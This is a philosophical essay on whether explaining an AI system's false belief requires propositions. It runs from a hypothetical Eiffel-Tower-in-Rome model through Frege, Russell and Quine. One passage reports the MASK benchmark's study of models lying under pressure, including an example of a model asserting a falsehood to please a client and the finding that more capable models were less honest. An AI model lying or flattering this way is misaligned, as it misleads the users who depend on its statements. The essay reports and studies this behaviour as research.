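# Propositional content and internal states in explaining false belief in AI systems

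## What would it be for an AI system to have a false belief?

A false belief is the state of taking something to be true when it is not. Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for such states with people in mind, and researchers now apply it to AI systems. Suppose a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome however a question was worded. It would say Rome when asked where the tower is. Its replies would also fit a tower in Rome if it were asked in French, or asked for the route there from Lyon, or asked which country a tourist must visit to climb it. No such model exists, though researchers have made something a little like it by editing a real model's weights.

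The obvious explanation of these replies is that the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. On the usual philosophical account, the words after "believes that" refer to a *proposition*, which is the content of a sentence or belief. A proposition is true or false, and different speakers and sentences can share it. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "La tour Eiffel est à Rome" express the same proposition. But someone who understood the model's workings well enough might instead explain the replies by describing a state inside the model, what produces it, how it affects the output and how it goes wrong. Would that explanation still need the proposition?

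Whether language models really believe anything is a separate dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey positions that range from calling such talk a category error to taking it literally. The Rome example needs only a thin sense of "belief". Functionalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, hold that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role: perception and inference typically produce it, and it typically leads to assertions and, together with desires, to action. That list does not include consciousness. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an even thinner notion of "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to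 Language Models*, he credits chatbots with "quasi-beliefs".

### False outputs, lies, bad predictions and other people's mistakes

One false output is weak evidence of a false belief. A chatbot chooses each *token* (a word or a piece of a word) in a reply from a probability distribution, usually with some randomness, so a model that answers "Paris" ninety-nine times may answer "Rome" on the hundredth. An oddly worded prompt can also produce a wrong answer, even without randomness. Chalmers's working rule is that if a system stably gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief. If the answer changes with the prompt or the occasion, the system seems to make different judgments at different times and to have no settled belief.

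He compares the unstable cases to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between" believing. Schwitzgebel (2008), *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, gives the example of a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were unequal. It seems a mistake to demand a yes or no about what that person believes, and it may also be a mistake with a language model on many topics, though the Rome model is deliberately the easy case.

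A stable wrong answer suggests a false belief but doesn't establish one, because it can also come from a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests for this difference. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver take it to be true, and it counts a model as inaccurate when the belief itself is false. By these definitions, a model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but writes "Rome" in a brochure to please a client is accurate but lying, while a model that writes "Rome" because it believes the tower is there is inaccurate but honest.

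For each of 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues gave a model one prompt that created pressure to assert a falsehood. To find B, they then asked about the same matter three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions if the matter was a plain yes or no. They recorded "no belief" if the neutral answers conflicted or the model lacked the knowledge. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

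That is good evidence that lying and being wrong are different failures, though the measure of belief is fairly modest. It would classify a model that lied consistently, even under neutral questioning, as sincerely mistaken. Ren and colleagues also wrote the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not check separately whether the models had it.

Errors in predicting text differ from errors about the world. Developers first train a language model to reduce its prediction errors on huge amounts of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a news story in that text begins "The Eiffel Tower is in urgent need of paint", and the model had put most of its probability on "Paris" after the word "in". It predicted the text badly but got nothing wrong about the tower. A model can also predict text very well by reproducing a falsehood, if the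 text repeats a popular misconception.

Some people conclude from this that a language model can only be wrong about tokens, an inference Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, and it ignores later training that rewards other things, such as helpful and honest answers. A more careful worry is about what the believer is supposed to be. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense is just a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot. He thinks it is misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs, and that the word needs fewer caveats as the surrounding system does more. The Rome model is best understood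 as the whole chatbot, which takes questions and returns answers.

Psychologists, finally, use the phrase "false-belief task" for a test of something else. In the standard version one character puts an object in a box, and a second character moves it to a basket, sometimes while the first is away. The question is where the first character thinks the object is. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran 192 such passages through 41 language models whose weights anyone can download, most of them small by current standards. At the end of each passage ("John believes the book is in the...") they computed

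$$\log P(\text{box}) - \log P(\text{basket}),$$

which is positive when the model favours the box. In 14 of the 41 models this quantity shifted reliably with whether John had been present for the move. The best models reached 74.5% accuracy, against about 82.7% for people.

Suppose John does not see a book being moved from a box to a basket, and a model must complete a sentence about where he thinks the book is. If the model answers "box", it has reported John's belief correctly, and the mistake is John's. If it consistently answers "basket", it might well have a false belief, but about John and not about the book. Success on such tasks is therefore evidence about whether a system can represent other believers, but provides little evidence about whether its own states can be false.

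### Weights, activations and what they stand for

We need to know what kinds of internal state a model has before we can ask whether one could explain the Rome answers. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in *layers*, and each connection between units has a number called a *weight*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the output on. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use.

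When somebody types a question, the network turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer then revises these lists, drawing on the lists for other tokens in the text. This is how the list for "it" can come to reflect which noun "it" refers to. The numbers that the units produce are called *activations*. They last for the length of the computation, and at the end the network turns them into probabilities for the next token. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the Rome model assigns the highest probability to "Rome".

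Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. The vehicle in the Rome model might be a pattern of several thousand activations at some middle layer, which an engineer can locate, record, copy or overwrite. The content is harder to identify, because the activations are numbers, and measuring them alone will not show that they concern a tower. Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be able to be incorrect. A pattern that merely correlates with some feature of the input does not automatically meet this condition.

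A state with the right content may still fail to be a belief. If a user asks a model with accurate knowledge of geography for a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model's activations may well contain a pattern that represents the tower as being there, even though the model has made no mistake. The distinction between *attitude* and proposition explains how this is possible. Philosophers report mental states in the form "S believes that P", "S hopes that P" or "S supposes that P", where the proposition stays fixed and the attitude varies. Belief differs from other attitudes in how it depends on the facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the subject wants.

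*Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the same point against quick arguments for belief in language models. The paper argues that even if a network's internal states represent the world, we still have to show that some of them are beliefs, which are distinguished from other representations by the standard of correctness that applies to them. So finding a tower-in-Rome pattern inside a model shows at most that the model represents the tower as being in Rome. Whether the model has a false belief also depends on whether it relies on that pattern when answering factual questions and planning routes, or only when telling a story.

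### Stored errors and passing ones

People still believe things while they are asleep. Philosophers call a belief *dispositional* when a person has it without its being active, as in sleep, and *occurrent* when it is currently active. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve's belief that birds are cute is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and dispositional for most of the rest of her life. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, with dispositional attitudes corresponding to weights and occurrent ones to activations. When no computer is running the Rome model, its weights are still stored on disk, and the model would answer "Rome" if it were run and asked. While it is answering, there is also a pattern of activations.

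The correspondence is useful because it separates two explanations that "it believes that the tower is in Rome" does not distinguish. If a user opens a conversation with a convincing report that engineers have moved the tower to Rome, a model with sound weights may represent the tower as being in Rome in its activations, but only until the conversation ends. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts of this kind ("new evidence suggests...") from their test because such prompts may change the belief they were trying to measure. The repairs also differ, since a better prompt would correct the misled model, whereas the Rome model, whose error is in its weights, would need new training or editing.

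A system's active judgment can disagree with its stored disposition, as in Schwitzgebel's example. A model could answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is and still direct every traveller to Rome to see it. The question of what it believes would then have no clear answer, however well we knew the weights. A system may also have beliefs that it does not store separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody supposes that the mind keeps a separate record of each. Similarly, the Rome model would deny that the tower is in Oslo or Lima. A stable pattern of answers is evidence of a disposition, but the disposition need not have a separate internal state for every proposition an observer could use to describe it.

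### Three questions in one

Does an explanation of the Rome answers need a proposition? That depends on what "need" covers, and at least three questions hide in it.

- **Do propositions exist as entities?** If the model and a confused tourist both believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, there seems to be some one thing that they both believe. On the view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls classical, that appearance is correct, and to believe is to stand in a relation to that thing. Other philosophers doubt that there is any such object.
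- **Must a state have truth conditions to be false?** A *truth condition* is how the world must be for a state or sentence to be true. It is hard to see how the Rome state could be false unless some arrangement of the world would have made it true. But a map with the tower drawn on the wrong river also gets the world wrong, and a map is not much like a sentence. Having a truth condition may ask less of a state than a relation to a proposition does.
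- **Does naming a proposition improve the explanation?** Chalmers concedes that a purely algorithmic account might in principle predict everything a system does, and that it will often predict better. His case for attitudes is that people could hardly follow such an account, that it would not tell them why the system acted as it did, and that it would miss generalizations. In the Rome model the generalization is that the English answer, the French answer and the route from Lyon all go wrong in the same way.

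Whether propositions exist is a separate question from whether we need them to explain a model's false belief. Ren and colleagues compare a model's statement under pressure with its neutral answers. A second language model maps each onto one shared item, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", and a program then checks whether the values match. The comparison would be very awkward without something in the role of a proposition. But a dataset line with a blank in it fills that role, and a researcher can use it without thinking that an abstract object exists behind it. Someone can also accept that propositions exist and still hold that the engineer who has to repair the Rome model needs to know only which weights produce the answer and how to change them.

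## Why did false belief lead philosophers to posit propositions?

A tourist's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris might be explained as a relation between her and the fact that it is there. This explanation doesn't work for the Rome model's belief that the tower is in Rome, because there is no such fact. Yet the model still believes something specific, since it would have a different belief if it put the tower in Oslo.

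The puzzle of false belief is at least as old as Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates asks how anyone could believe what is not. Around 1900 two founders of modern logic, Gottlob Frege in Germany and Bertrand Russell in Britain, answered it by positing propositions, though Russell soon rejected his own answer.

### The argument from false belief

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Believing is a relation between a believer and what the believer believes.
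2. A relation can hold only between things that exist. Nobody can stand beside a tower that does not exist.
3. When a belief is false, the fact that would have made it true does not exist.
4. So what someone believes, when the belief is false, is not a fact.
5. True and false beliefs have the same kind of object.
6. So what anyone believes, truly or falsely, is something that exists whether or not it is true. Philosophers call it a proposition.

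The claim that true and false beliefs have the same kind of object is the least obvious of these. Russell defended it in a 1910 essay in *Philosophical Essays*. He argued that if true beliefs were relations to facts and false ones were something else, the two would differ intrinsically, and we could find out whether a belief is true just by examining it. We can't. For example, an engineer who had inspected every activation in the Rome model would still have to find out where the tower is. But the argument has a gap, because true and false beliefs might differ in what they are related to without our being able to tell by examining them. A perfect forgery, similarly, differs from a real banknote in where it came from, even though inspection can't reveal the difference.

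The claim that relations need existing things is also open to doubt. People have looked for the Fountain of Youth, which doesn't exist. If believing is like looking for something, a false belief may not need an existing object. Russell noticed a similar problem with jealousy. Othello is jealous of Desdemona's love for Cassio, but she does not love Cassio. Russell concluded that jealousy relates three people, rather than one person to a love affair.

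A different argument starts from inference. Suppose everything the tourist believes is false, and she believes that the Colosseum is in Lyon. It follows that it is false that the Colosseum is in Lyon. In logical notation, with $t$ for the tourist, $B$ for believing, $F$ for being false and $p$ for what she believes:

$$\forall x\,(Btx \to Fx),\qquad Btp,\qquad \therefore\; Fp$$

This argument is valid only if $p$ stands for the same thing in the second premise and in the conclusion, and that thing must be something that a person can believe and that can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives related examples, such as the inference that if Sara believes everything that Galileo says, and Galileo says that the earth moves, then Sara believes that the earth moves. These inferences require that what one person says can be what another believes, whereas the argument from false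 belief would allow each believer a private object of belief.

These inferences are weaker evidence for propositions than the notation suggests. As the same article points out, some philosophers let $p$ stand for a sentence, in English or in the mind, and the inferences are just as valid. There is also a puzzle associated with Arthur Prior. If "that the earth moves" is a name for a proposition, then Cardinal Bellarmine, who feared that the earth moves, should have feared the proposition that the earth moves. But he could fear that the earth moves without fearing any proposition. "Sara hopes the proposition that Galileo is right" isn't grammatical. So the words after "believes that" do not behave quite like a name.

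### Frege's thoughts

Frege called propositions *thoughts*, but he did not mean mental events. In *Negation*, Frege (1919) argued against the suggestion that only true thoughts exist, and his argument does not depend on whether believing is a relation.

One reason concerns questions. We have to understand a question before we can work out its answer, so what we understand cannot depend on the answer's being yes. For example, hardly anyone can tell at a glance whether $(21/20)^{100}$ is greater than $\sqrt[10]{10^{21}}$. (It is, since the numbers are about 131.5 and 125.9.) If there were no false thoughts, a question whose answer was no would have had no sense, and nobody could have answered it.

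Conditional sentences raise the same difficulty. A juror may accept that if the accused was in Rome on the day of a murder, he is innocent of it, without knowing where he was or whether he did it. If he was not in Rome, the "if" clause expresses a false thought. Without that thought, the clause would be senseless, and so would the whole sentence, yet the juror was right to accept it. Denying a false thought also requires that there be a thought to deny. Frege wrote, "I cannot negate what is not there."

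The jury example also shows that people share false thoughts. Jurors who answer no to "Was the accused in Rome?" must all be rejecting the same thought, or trial by jury would be silly.

All these cases depend on a distinction between *grasping* a thought and *judging* it to be true. An investigator may grasp a thought years before she judges it true, if she ever does. A model writing fiction also needs false contents. This is probably the best argument for such contents, because it does not treat them as a device for explaining error. It is less clear that the argument establishes a special class of objects. Frege held that thoughts are abstract and belong to a "third realm" that is neither physical nor mental. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such things have no causal effects. A Fregean thought could therefore be the content of the Rome model's state, but it could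 not make the model print "Rome", as the activations do.

### Russell's "objective falsehoods"

In 1903 Russell also held that propositions exist independently of minds, but he thought they were made up of the things they are about. On this view, the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome contains the tower itself, the city and the relation of being in. He made an exception for phrases of the form "the so-and-so". As Alford-Duguid and Amijee describe it, such a phrase contributes a concept, which picks out an object if there is one. Russell thought that false propositions exist just as true ones do, and that nobody could explain truth and falsehood in simpler terms.

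By 1910 Russell could no longer accept this. His example in *Philosophical Essays* was Charles I of England, who died on the scaffold. The belief that he died there might have the event of his death as its object. But no event corresponds to the belief that he died in his bed, so its object would have to be something like "that Charles I died in his bed". Russell gave some weight to the feeling that this phrase is incomplete and names nothing until we add "I believe" or "I deny". His main complaint was that if such objects existed, the world would contain falsehoods that did not depend on anyone's judging anything. He found that almost incredible, because he thought there could be no falsehood without minds to make mistakes. It would also leave the difference between truth and falsehood a mystery, since truths and falsehoods would simply be two sorts of object.

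Frege's distinction between grasping and judging answers part of this. A mistake occurs only when somebody judges a false thought to be true, so a universe without minds could contain false thoughts but no mistakes. The complaint about mystery is harder to answer. Saying that truth is a basic property of some propositions does not explain why the tower's location, rather than the height of Mount Etna, determines whether a certain proposition is true.

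### Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio

Russell's way out was to deny that a belief has a single object. This is his *multiple-relation theory* of judgment. In his 1912 chapter *Truth and Falsehood* he points out that some relations need more than two terms. York is between London and Edinburgh, and if there were only two places in the world then nothing could be between anything. Believing, he thought, is another such relation. Othello believes falsely that Desdemona loves Cassio, and the two theories analyse his belief differently:

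$$\text{one object:}\quad \text{Believes}(\text{Othello},\ \text{that Desdemona loves Cassio})$$

$$\text{several objects:}\quad \text{Believes}(\text{Othello},\ \text{Desdemona},\ \text{loving},\ \text{Cassio})$$

If we treat the play as history, every term on the second line exists, but there is no complex in which loving actually joins Desdemona to Cassio. Russell calls this complex "Desdemona's love for Cassio", and the belief is true if it exists and false otherwise. Likewise, the Rome model would be related to the tower, to being in and to Rome, all of which exist, and its belief would be false because being in does not join the tower to Rome. The theory thus explains falsehood by the absence of a complex and does not need false objects.

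It also makes the inference about the tourist harder to explain, because there is no longer one thing, $p$, for her to believe. We might say instead that whenever she believes something of the form *a has R to b*, *a* does not have *R* to *b*. But if Othello believes that Cassio gave Bianca the handkerchief, his belief relates five terms, counting Othello, so that form does not cover it. We would need a separate generalization for each form a belief can take.

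Two objections did more damage, one of them about word order. Othello might have believed that Cassio loves Desdemona, and this belief has the same terms as his belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. In 1910 Russell replied that loving comes before the mind with a direction, from one person to the other. But a love that already runs from Desdemona to Cassio looks very much like Desdemona's love for Cassio, which does not exist. In 1912 he said instead that believing sets the order. Loving, as it occurs in the belief, was now "a brick in the structure, not the cement", and the cement was believing. This avoids positing a love that does not exist, but coming earlier or later in Othello's belief is not the same as being the lover or the beloved. Russell did not supply the rule we would need to get from places in the belief to roles in the loving.

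In 1913 Ludwig Wittgenstein, then Russell's student, pressed the other objection, that Russell's theory does not rule out believing nonsense. If believing just relates a mind to several things in some order, Othello should be able to believe that loving Desdemonas Cassio. But there is nothing there to believe, even falsely. Russell did require that one of the objects be a relation, but this example meets that requirement because loving is a relation. He could add that the relation must be in the right place and that the other things must be of a kind it can relate. But that amounts to requiring that the objects could combine into a fact, which is what he needed to explain. In an unfinished book from the same year, he added a further object, the form of the belief (roughly, "something has some relation to something"). Adding another object does not explain how the objects fit together, and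 Russell abandoned the book.

He did not go back to his old view. In 1918 he wrote that "obviously propositions are nothing", although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he managed to do without them. The two objections count against treating a belief as a relation to a list, but other accounts without propositions may avoid them.

### Four accounts of what a proposition is

Philosophers who continued to posit propositions had to say what they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005), people use the word for the primary bearers of truth and falsity, for what we believe, for what that-clauses refer to and for what sentences mean. It quotes David Lewis's suspicion that the notion is "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata", in which case no single thing could fit all four descriptions.

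People and language models get sums wrong, and these errors are a good test of accounts of content because a false sum such as 7 + 5 = 13 could not have been true. The tower, by contrast, could have been in Rome if its builders had put it there. The table gives the content of each error on four accounts. A *possible world* is a complete way things could have been, and to *predicate* a property of something is to represent it as having that property.

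| Account | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | 7 + 5 = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Fregean senses | Ways of thinking of the tower, of being in and of Rome, combined in order | A way of thinking of a number as the sum of 7 and 5, combined with ways of thinking of equality and of 13 |
| Russellian structures | The tower itself, the relation of being in and the city, bound together in order | Addition together with 7 and 5, the relation of equality and the number 13, bound together in order |
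| Sets of possible worlds | The set of worlds in which the tower is in Rome | The empty set |
| Types of mental act | The act of predicating being in Rome of the tower | The act of predicating equality of the sum of 7 and 5 and the number 13 |

**Fregean senses.** Frege called a way of thinking of something a *sense*. He introduced senses to explain how the Babylonians could believe that Hesperus shines in the evening without believing that Phosphorus does, although both are the planet Venus. Senses also help explain how a child can believe that 7 + 5 = 13 without believing that 12 = 13, since "7 + 5" and "12" pick out the same number in different ways. They would also help with a model less consistent than ours, one that placed "the Eiffel Tower" in Rome and "the Iron Lady" (a nickname for the same tower) in Paris. A Fregean could say that this model has two ways of thinking of one tower.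 But we would then need to know what makes two states of a network different ways of thinking rather than the same one.

**Russellian structures.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) writes the proposition that Jason loves Patty as $[j[L[p]]]$, where the letters stand for the man, the relation and the woman themselves. Our example would be $[e[I[r]]]$, for the tower, being in and Rome. Such a proposition is clearly about the tower and Rome, but something has to bind its parts together. If the tower's actually being in Rome bound them, the proposition could never be false. Othello's belief raised the same problem. Sums also need special treatment. If "7 + 5" contributed only the number it refers to, the child would believe that 12 = 13, so the table has addition and its two numbers as a part. The model with two names for the tower is a harder case. If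 both names contribute only the tower, the difference between its two beliefs must lie in something other than what they attribute to the tower, perhaps in the internal states that carry them.

**Sets of possible worlds.** Here a proposition is the set of worlds in which a sentence is true:

$$[\![S]\!] = \{\,w : S \text{ is true in } w\,\}$$

A belief is false if the actual world is not in the set of possible worlds that is its content. This is the simplest of the four accounts of falsehood, and it doesn't have to explain what holds the parts of a proposition together, because a set of worlds has no parts of that kind. But it fails badly for sums. There is no world in which 7 + 5 = 13, in which 7 + 5 = 14, or in which there is a greatest prime number, so the set is empty in each case. All these errors therefore have the same content, and anyone who makes one of them makes them all. Necessary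 truths also all have the same content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 would thereby believe that there is no greatest natural number.

A cashier who thinks that 7 + 5 is 13 and one who thinks it is 14 will ask for different amounts of money, but the account can't explain why, because it gives both beliefs the same content, the empty set. Robert Stalnaker, who defends a version of the account, replies that mathematical mistakes are really mistakes about which truths our sentences express. That may be right about someone who misreads a symbol, but it is much less plausible for someone who knows what all the symbols mean and forgets to carry a one. Other philosophers add impossible worlds, including some in which 7 + 5 is 13 and others in which it is 14. The two beliefs then differ in content, but only because we have stipulated worlds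 that differ in this way.

Scott Soames and Peter Hanks try to explain why propositions represent anything by treating them as types of mental act. A thinker who predicates wisdom of Socrates represents him as wise, and the act is accurate only if he is wise. The proposition is the type of act, which many people can perform, just as many people can sing one song. Hanks divides it into referring to Socrates, expressing the property of wisdom and predicating that property of him. This answers the complaint that propositions are mysterious better than the early Russell did, but it relies heavily on the notion of predicating. Anyone who applied it to a language model would have to say which of the model's computations count as predicating.

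Båve, in *Problems for Russellian Act-Type Theories*, argues that sums are also a problem for these theories. Soames says that we *directly* predicate a property of something when we have that thing in mind. For phrases such as "2 + 2" he adds *mediate* predication, in which we aim at whatever number the sum determines. But the belief that 7 + 5 = 13 has a sum on one side and a plain number on the other, so equality would have to be predicated mediately of one and directly of the other. Reversing the equation would require another kind of predication, and Båve thinks Soames would end up with infinitely many. Hanks might say that the believer refers to 12 indirectly, as the sum of 7 and 5. Båve replies that a person who gets a sum wrong may never have the right answer in mind, and so predicates nothing of it.

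Båve prefers acts that combine concepts instead of things in the world. In his notation the child's error would be

$$C(\text{EQUALS},\ C(\text{PLUS},\ \text{SEVEN},\ \text{FIVE}),\ \text{THIRTEEN})$$

where $C$ is the act of combining concepts in a given order. This handles false sums neatly, and it keeps the belief that 7 + 5 = 13 apart from the belief that 12 = 13. It does so by bringing back the Fregean question of when two concepts are the same. W. V. O. Quine, the best-known critic of propositions, complained that nobody had given a clear answer to that sort of question.

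## Why did Quine reject propositions, and what did he use instead?

Quine cannot have rejected propositions just because they are abstract, since he came to accept classes, which are abstract too. He accepted them because science needs mathematics and he saw no way to do mathematics without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, his mature view was that only physical objects and sets really exist. People often call him a nominalist, meaning that he denied the existence of abstract objects such as numbers and classes, but that describes only his earlier view. In 1947 he and Nelson Goodman opened a joint paper, *Steps Toward a Constructive Nominalism*, by saying that they did not believe in abstract entities.

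He thought that propositions, unlike classes, lack a standard of identity. Classes *A* and *B* are the same class if and only if they have the same members:

$$A = B \iff \forall x\,(x \in A \leftrightarrow x \in B)$$

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, asks for something comparable for propositions. If $[p]$ is the proposition that a sentence *p* expresses, we need to complete the following:

$$[p] = [q] \iff \ \ldots$$

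Quine objected to propositions because we don't know which sentences express the same one. He didn't much mind what sort of thing a proposition was, and suggested that anyone who worried about that could treat a proposition as the class of all the sentences that express it.

### Do propositions need a standard of identity?

Many things we accept as real seem to lack a clear criterion of identity. Nobody can say exactly where one mountain stops and the next begins, or how many planks a carpenter can replace before a ship becomes a different ship, yet we don't conclude that there are no mountains or ships. Why should propositions have to meet a stricter standard?

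Quine held that vagueness is a feature of words, not of the things they refer to. On this view, the word "Everest" does not settle which of many overlapping pieces of rock it names, but each piece is clearly distinct from the others. Propositions pose a greater problem because we have no clearly distinct candidates among which our words could be vague.

He was prepared to apply the same test to physics. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) discusses results in quantum statistics that seem to leave no difference between two particles of the same kind being in places *a* and *b* and those particles having swapped places. He took this as a reason to consider giving up particles and talking only about the states of places. But physicists still talk about electrons because electrons are so useful in physics, and a defender of propositions could appeal to usefulness too. So demanding a standard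 of identity is not enough. Quine also needs to show that nobody could supply one even in principle, and that propositions serve no useful purpose.

### The trouble with synonymy

The usual proposal is that two sentences express the same proposition when they are synonymous. Quine asked only for a rough account of synonymy in terms of what speakers are disposed to say and do. He chose those terms because children learn a language by observing what other people say and by having their own attempts corrected. He concluded that behaviour could reveal everything there is to meaning.

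His own behavioural notion is *stimulus meaning*. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker, consists of the sensory stimulations that would prompt her to assent to it and those that would prompt her to dissent. This works well for "It's raining", but it also counts things as synonymous that are not. In Quine's example, an explorer calls a mountain "Everest" when he sees it from Tibet and "Gaurisankar" when he sees it from Nepal, and then discovers that he has been looking at one peak. From then on the same sights prompt him to use either name, so the names now have the same stimulus meaning for him. Yet he learned some geography, and nothing about words. (The real Gaurisankar is a different mountain, so the example contains a false belief of its own.)

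Other philosophers counted two sentences *p* and *q* as synonymous if "*p* if and only if *q*" is *analytic*, that is, true purely because of what its words mean. Many of them also thought that mathematics is analytic, which would make all mathematical truths express the same proposition, just as they do if propositions are sets of possible worlds. Rudolf Carnap, Quine's former teacher, also required the sentences to have matching structures built from synonymous parts, but this still depends on a prior notion of synonymy.

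Quine tried out a standard himself, under which two sentences express the same proposition if we can rewrite both in logical notation and then turn one into the other by logical steps and by swapping terms with the same stimulus meaning. He saw three problems with it. First, two sentences can be logically equivalent even when no expert could discover this in a reasonable time, so a person might believe one and not the other. Allowing fewer logical steps would help with this. Second, how finely we analyse a sentence when we rewrite it depends on our purpose. Third, the standard applies only within one language, whereas an English sentence and a French one are supposed to be able to express the same proposition.

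Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson defended synonymy against Quine. They argued that if it is senseless to talk of two sentences having the same meaning, then it is also senseless to talk of a sentence having meaning at all. Quine called this a fallacy of subtraction. A sentence can be meaningful without there being a thing that is its meaning, just as we can do something for the sake of a friend without there being such things as sakes. He later made a related point that lexicographers can write dictionary entries without any theory of synonymy. An entry teaches us how to use a word in sentences, sometimes by giving a substitute and sometimes by describing the thing or the usage.

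Grice and Strawson also proposed a test by which two sentences are synonymous if the same experiences would confirm or disconfirm both, whatever we assume about the truth of other sentences. Quine argued that this test is no stricter than sameness of stimulus meaning, because any two sentences with the same stimulus meaning would automatically pass it. The explorer's "That's Everest" and "That's Gaurisankar" would still count as synonyms.

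Quine's critics had a stronger argument when they appealed to intuition. Hardly anyone hesitates to call "bachelor" and "unmarried man" synonyms, and Quine accepted that we have such intuitions. He replied that they come in degrees, whereas two sentences either express the same proposition or don't. That seems right, but it shows only that ordinary synonymy is too imprecise for sorting sentences into propositions, not that synonymy makes no sense.

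### Two linguists, one language

Quine considered these difficulties minor compared with what he called the *indeterminacy of translation*. Suppose a linguist goes to live, without an interpreter, among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". She tries saying "Gavagai" herself on other occasions, and people assent when there is a rabbit and dissent when there isn't. She can be fairly confident that "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, amounts to "There's a rabbit".

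Most sentences are less closely tied to what is in view. To translate them, the translator has to divide what she hears into words and guess what each word contributes. "Gavagai", as a word, might stand for rabbits or for rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Pointing can't settle which, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit stage.

She might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but for that she needs a word for "is the same as". Suppose she thinks it is "blen". She points to one rabbit at two times, asks whether this gavagai blen that gavagai, and gets a yes. When she points to two rabbits, she gets a no. She concludes that "gavagai" means "rabbit". But a colleague who translated "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" and "blen" as "is a stage of the same animal as" would expect the same answers, because his translation of one word makes up for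 his translation of the other.

This is Quine's most famous example, but as he later pointed out, it doesn't illustrate his main thesis. The linguists disagree about what a word refers to but agree about when the whole sentence is true. His main thesis is that two complete translation manuals could fit everything people say and are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence in conflicting ways, so that one translation might even be true and the other false.

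Nobody has produced two such manuals for a real language, and Quine did not expect anyone to, because translating an unknown language from scratch even once is hard enough. He mentioned two artificial cases. Gerald Massey's manual translates every sentence as its opposite and treats whatever people volunteer as a denial, so somebody who seems to assert that all rabbits are white is taken to be denying that some rabbits are not white. Quine thought this reversal was gratuitous and found Edwin Levy's case, based on measurement in unusual geometries, more plausible.

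A simple case of that kind can be adapted from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Imagine people living in a large enclosed region who survey it with measuring rods. They accept two sentences, *A* and *B*, which two linguists translate differently:

| Sentence | First linguist | Second linguist |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Space is flat. | Space is curved. |
| *B* | Everything shrinks as it approaches the boundary. | Nothing changes size as it approaches the boundary. |

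If the details are right, including how light travels, every measurement will have the same result in a flat space where everything shrinks as in a curved space where nothing does. So each linguist can explain why these people accept *A* and *B*, and no survey they carry out will give a reason to prefer one translation over the other. The second linguist needs an extra rule, because the word she avoids translating as "shrinks" in *B* may well mean "shrinks" when people use it about wool in the wash. Quine allowed translators to use such rules. We might prefer the first manual because it is simpler, but he thought that different manuals could still tie for best.

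The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts in physics. Quine (1968), in *Replies*, answered that translation has a further problem. He thought that even the whole truth about nature, including everything that no one could observe, would not make one translation manual right and the other wrong, so there would be, in his phrase, "no fact of the matter" about which was right.

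This is a much stronger claim than the example supports. Quine considered the suggestion that a bilingual's nervous system might link each sentence to its translation. He accepted that it might, but said that another bilingual could have different links and speak both languages just as well. That answers people who think the links themselves determine meaning, but not someone who thinks that *A* is about flatness because of what caused people to develop it or what it is for. Philosophers still disagree about whether facts like those could settle the matter.

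But if Quine is right, anyone who says that *A* expresses a proposition has to say that at least one linguist has mistranslated it, even though nothing could ever show which one.

### Eternal sentences

Some philosophers posited propositions to be the things that are true or false. "I have a headache" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, so it seemed that truth must belong to whatever the sentence expresses on each occasion. Quine instead attributed truth and falsity to *eternal sentences*, whose truth value does not vary with speaker or time. "The door is open" is not eternal, but "The front door of 10 Downing Street is open at noon on 7 October 2026" is close enough if we read "is" as tenseless. To specify which proposition somebody expressed by saying "The door is open", we would have to produce an eternal sentence like this one anyway, so Quine thought we could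 call that sentence true or false without also positing a proposition.

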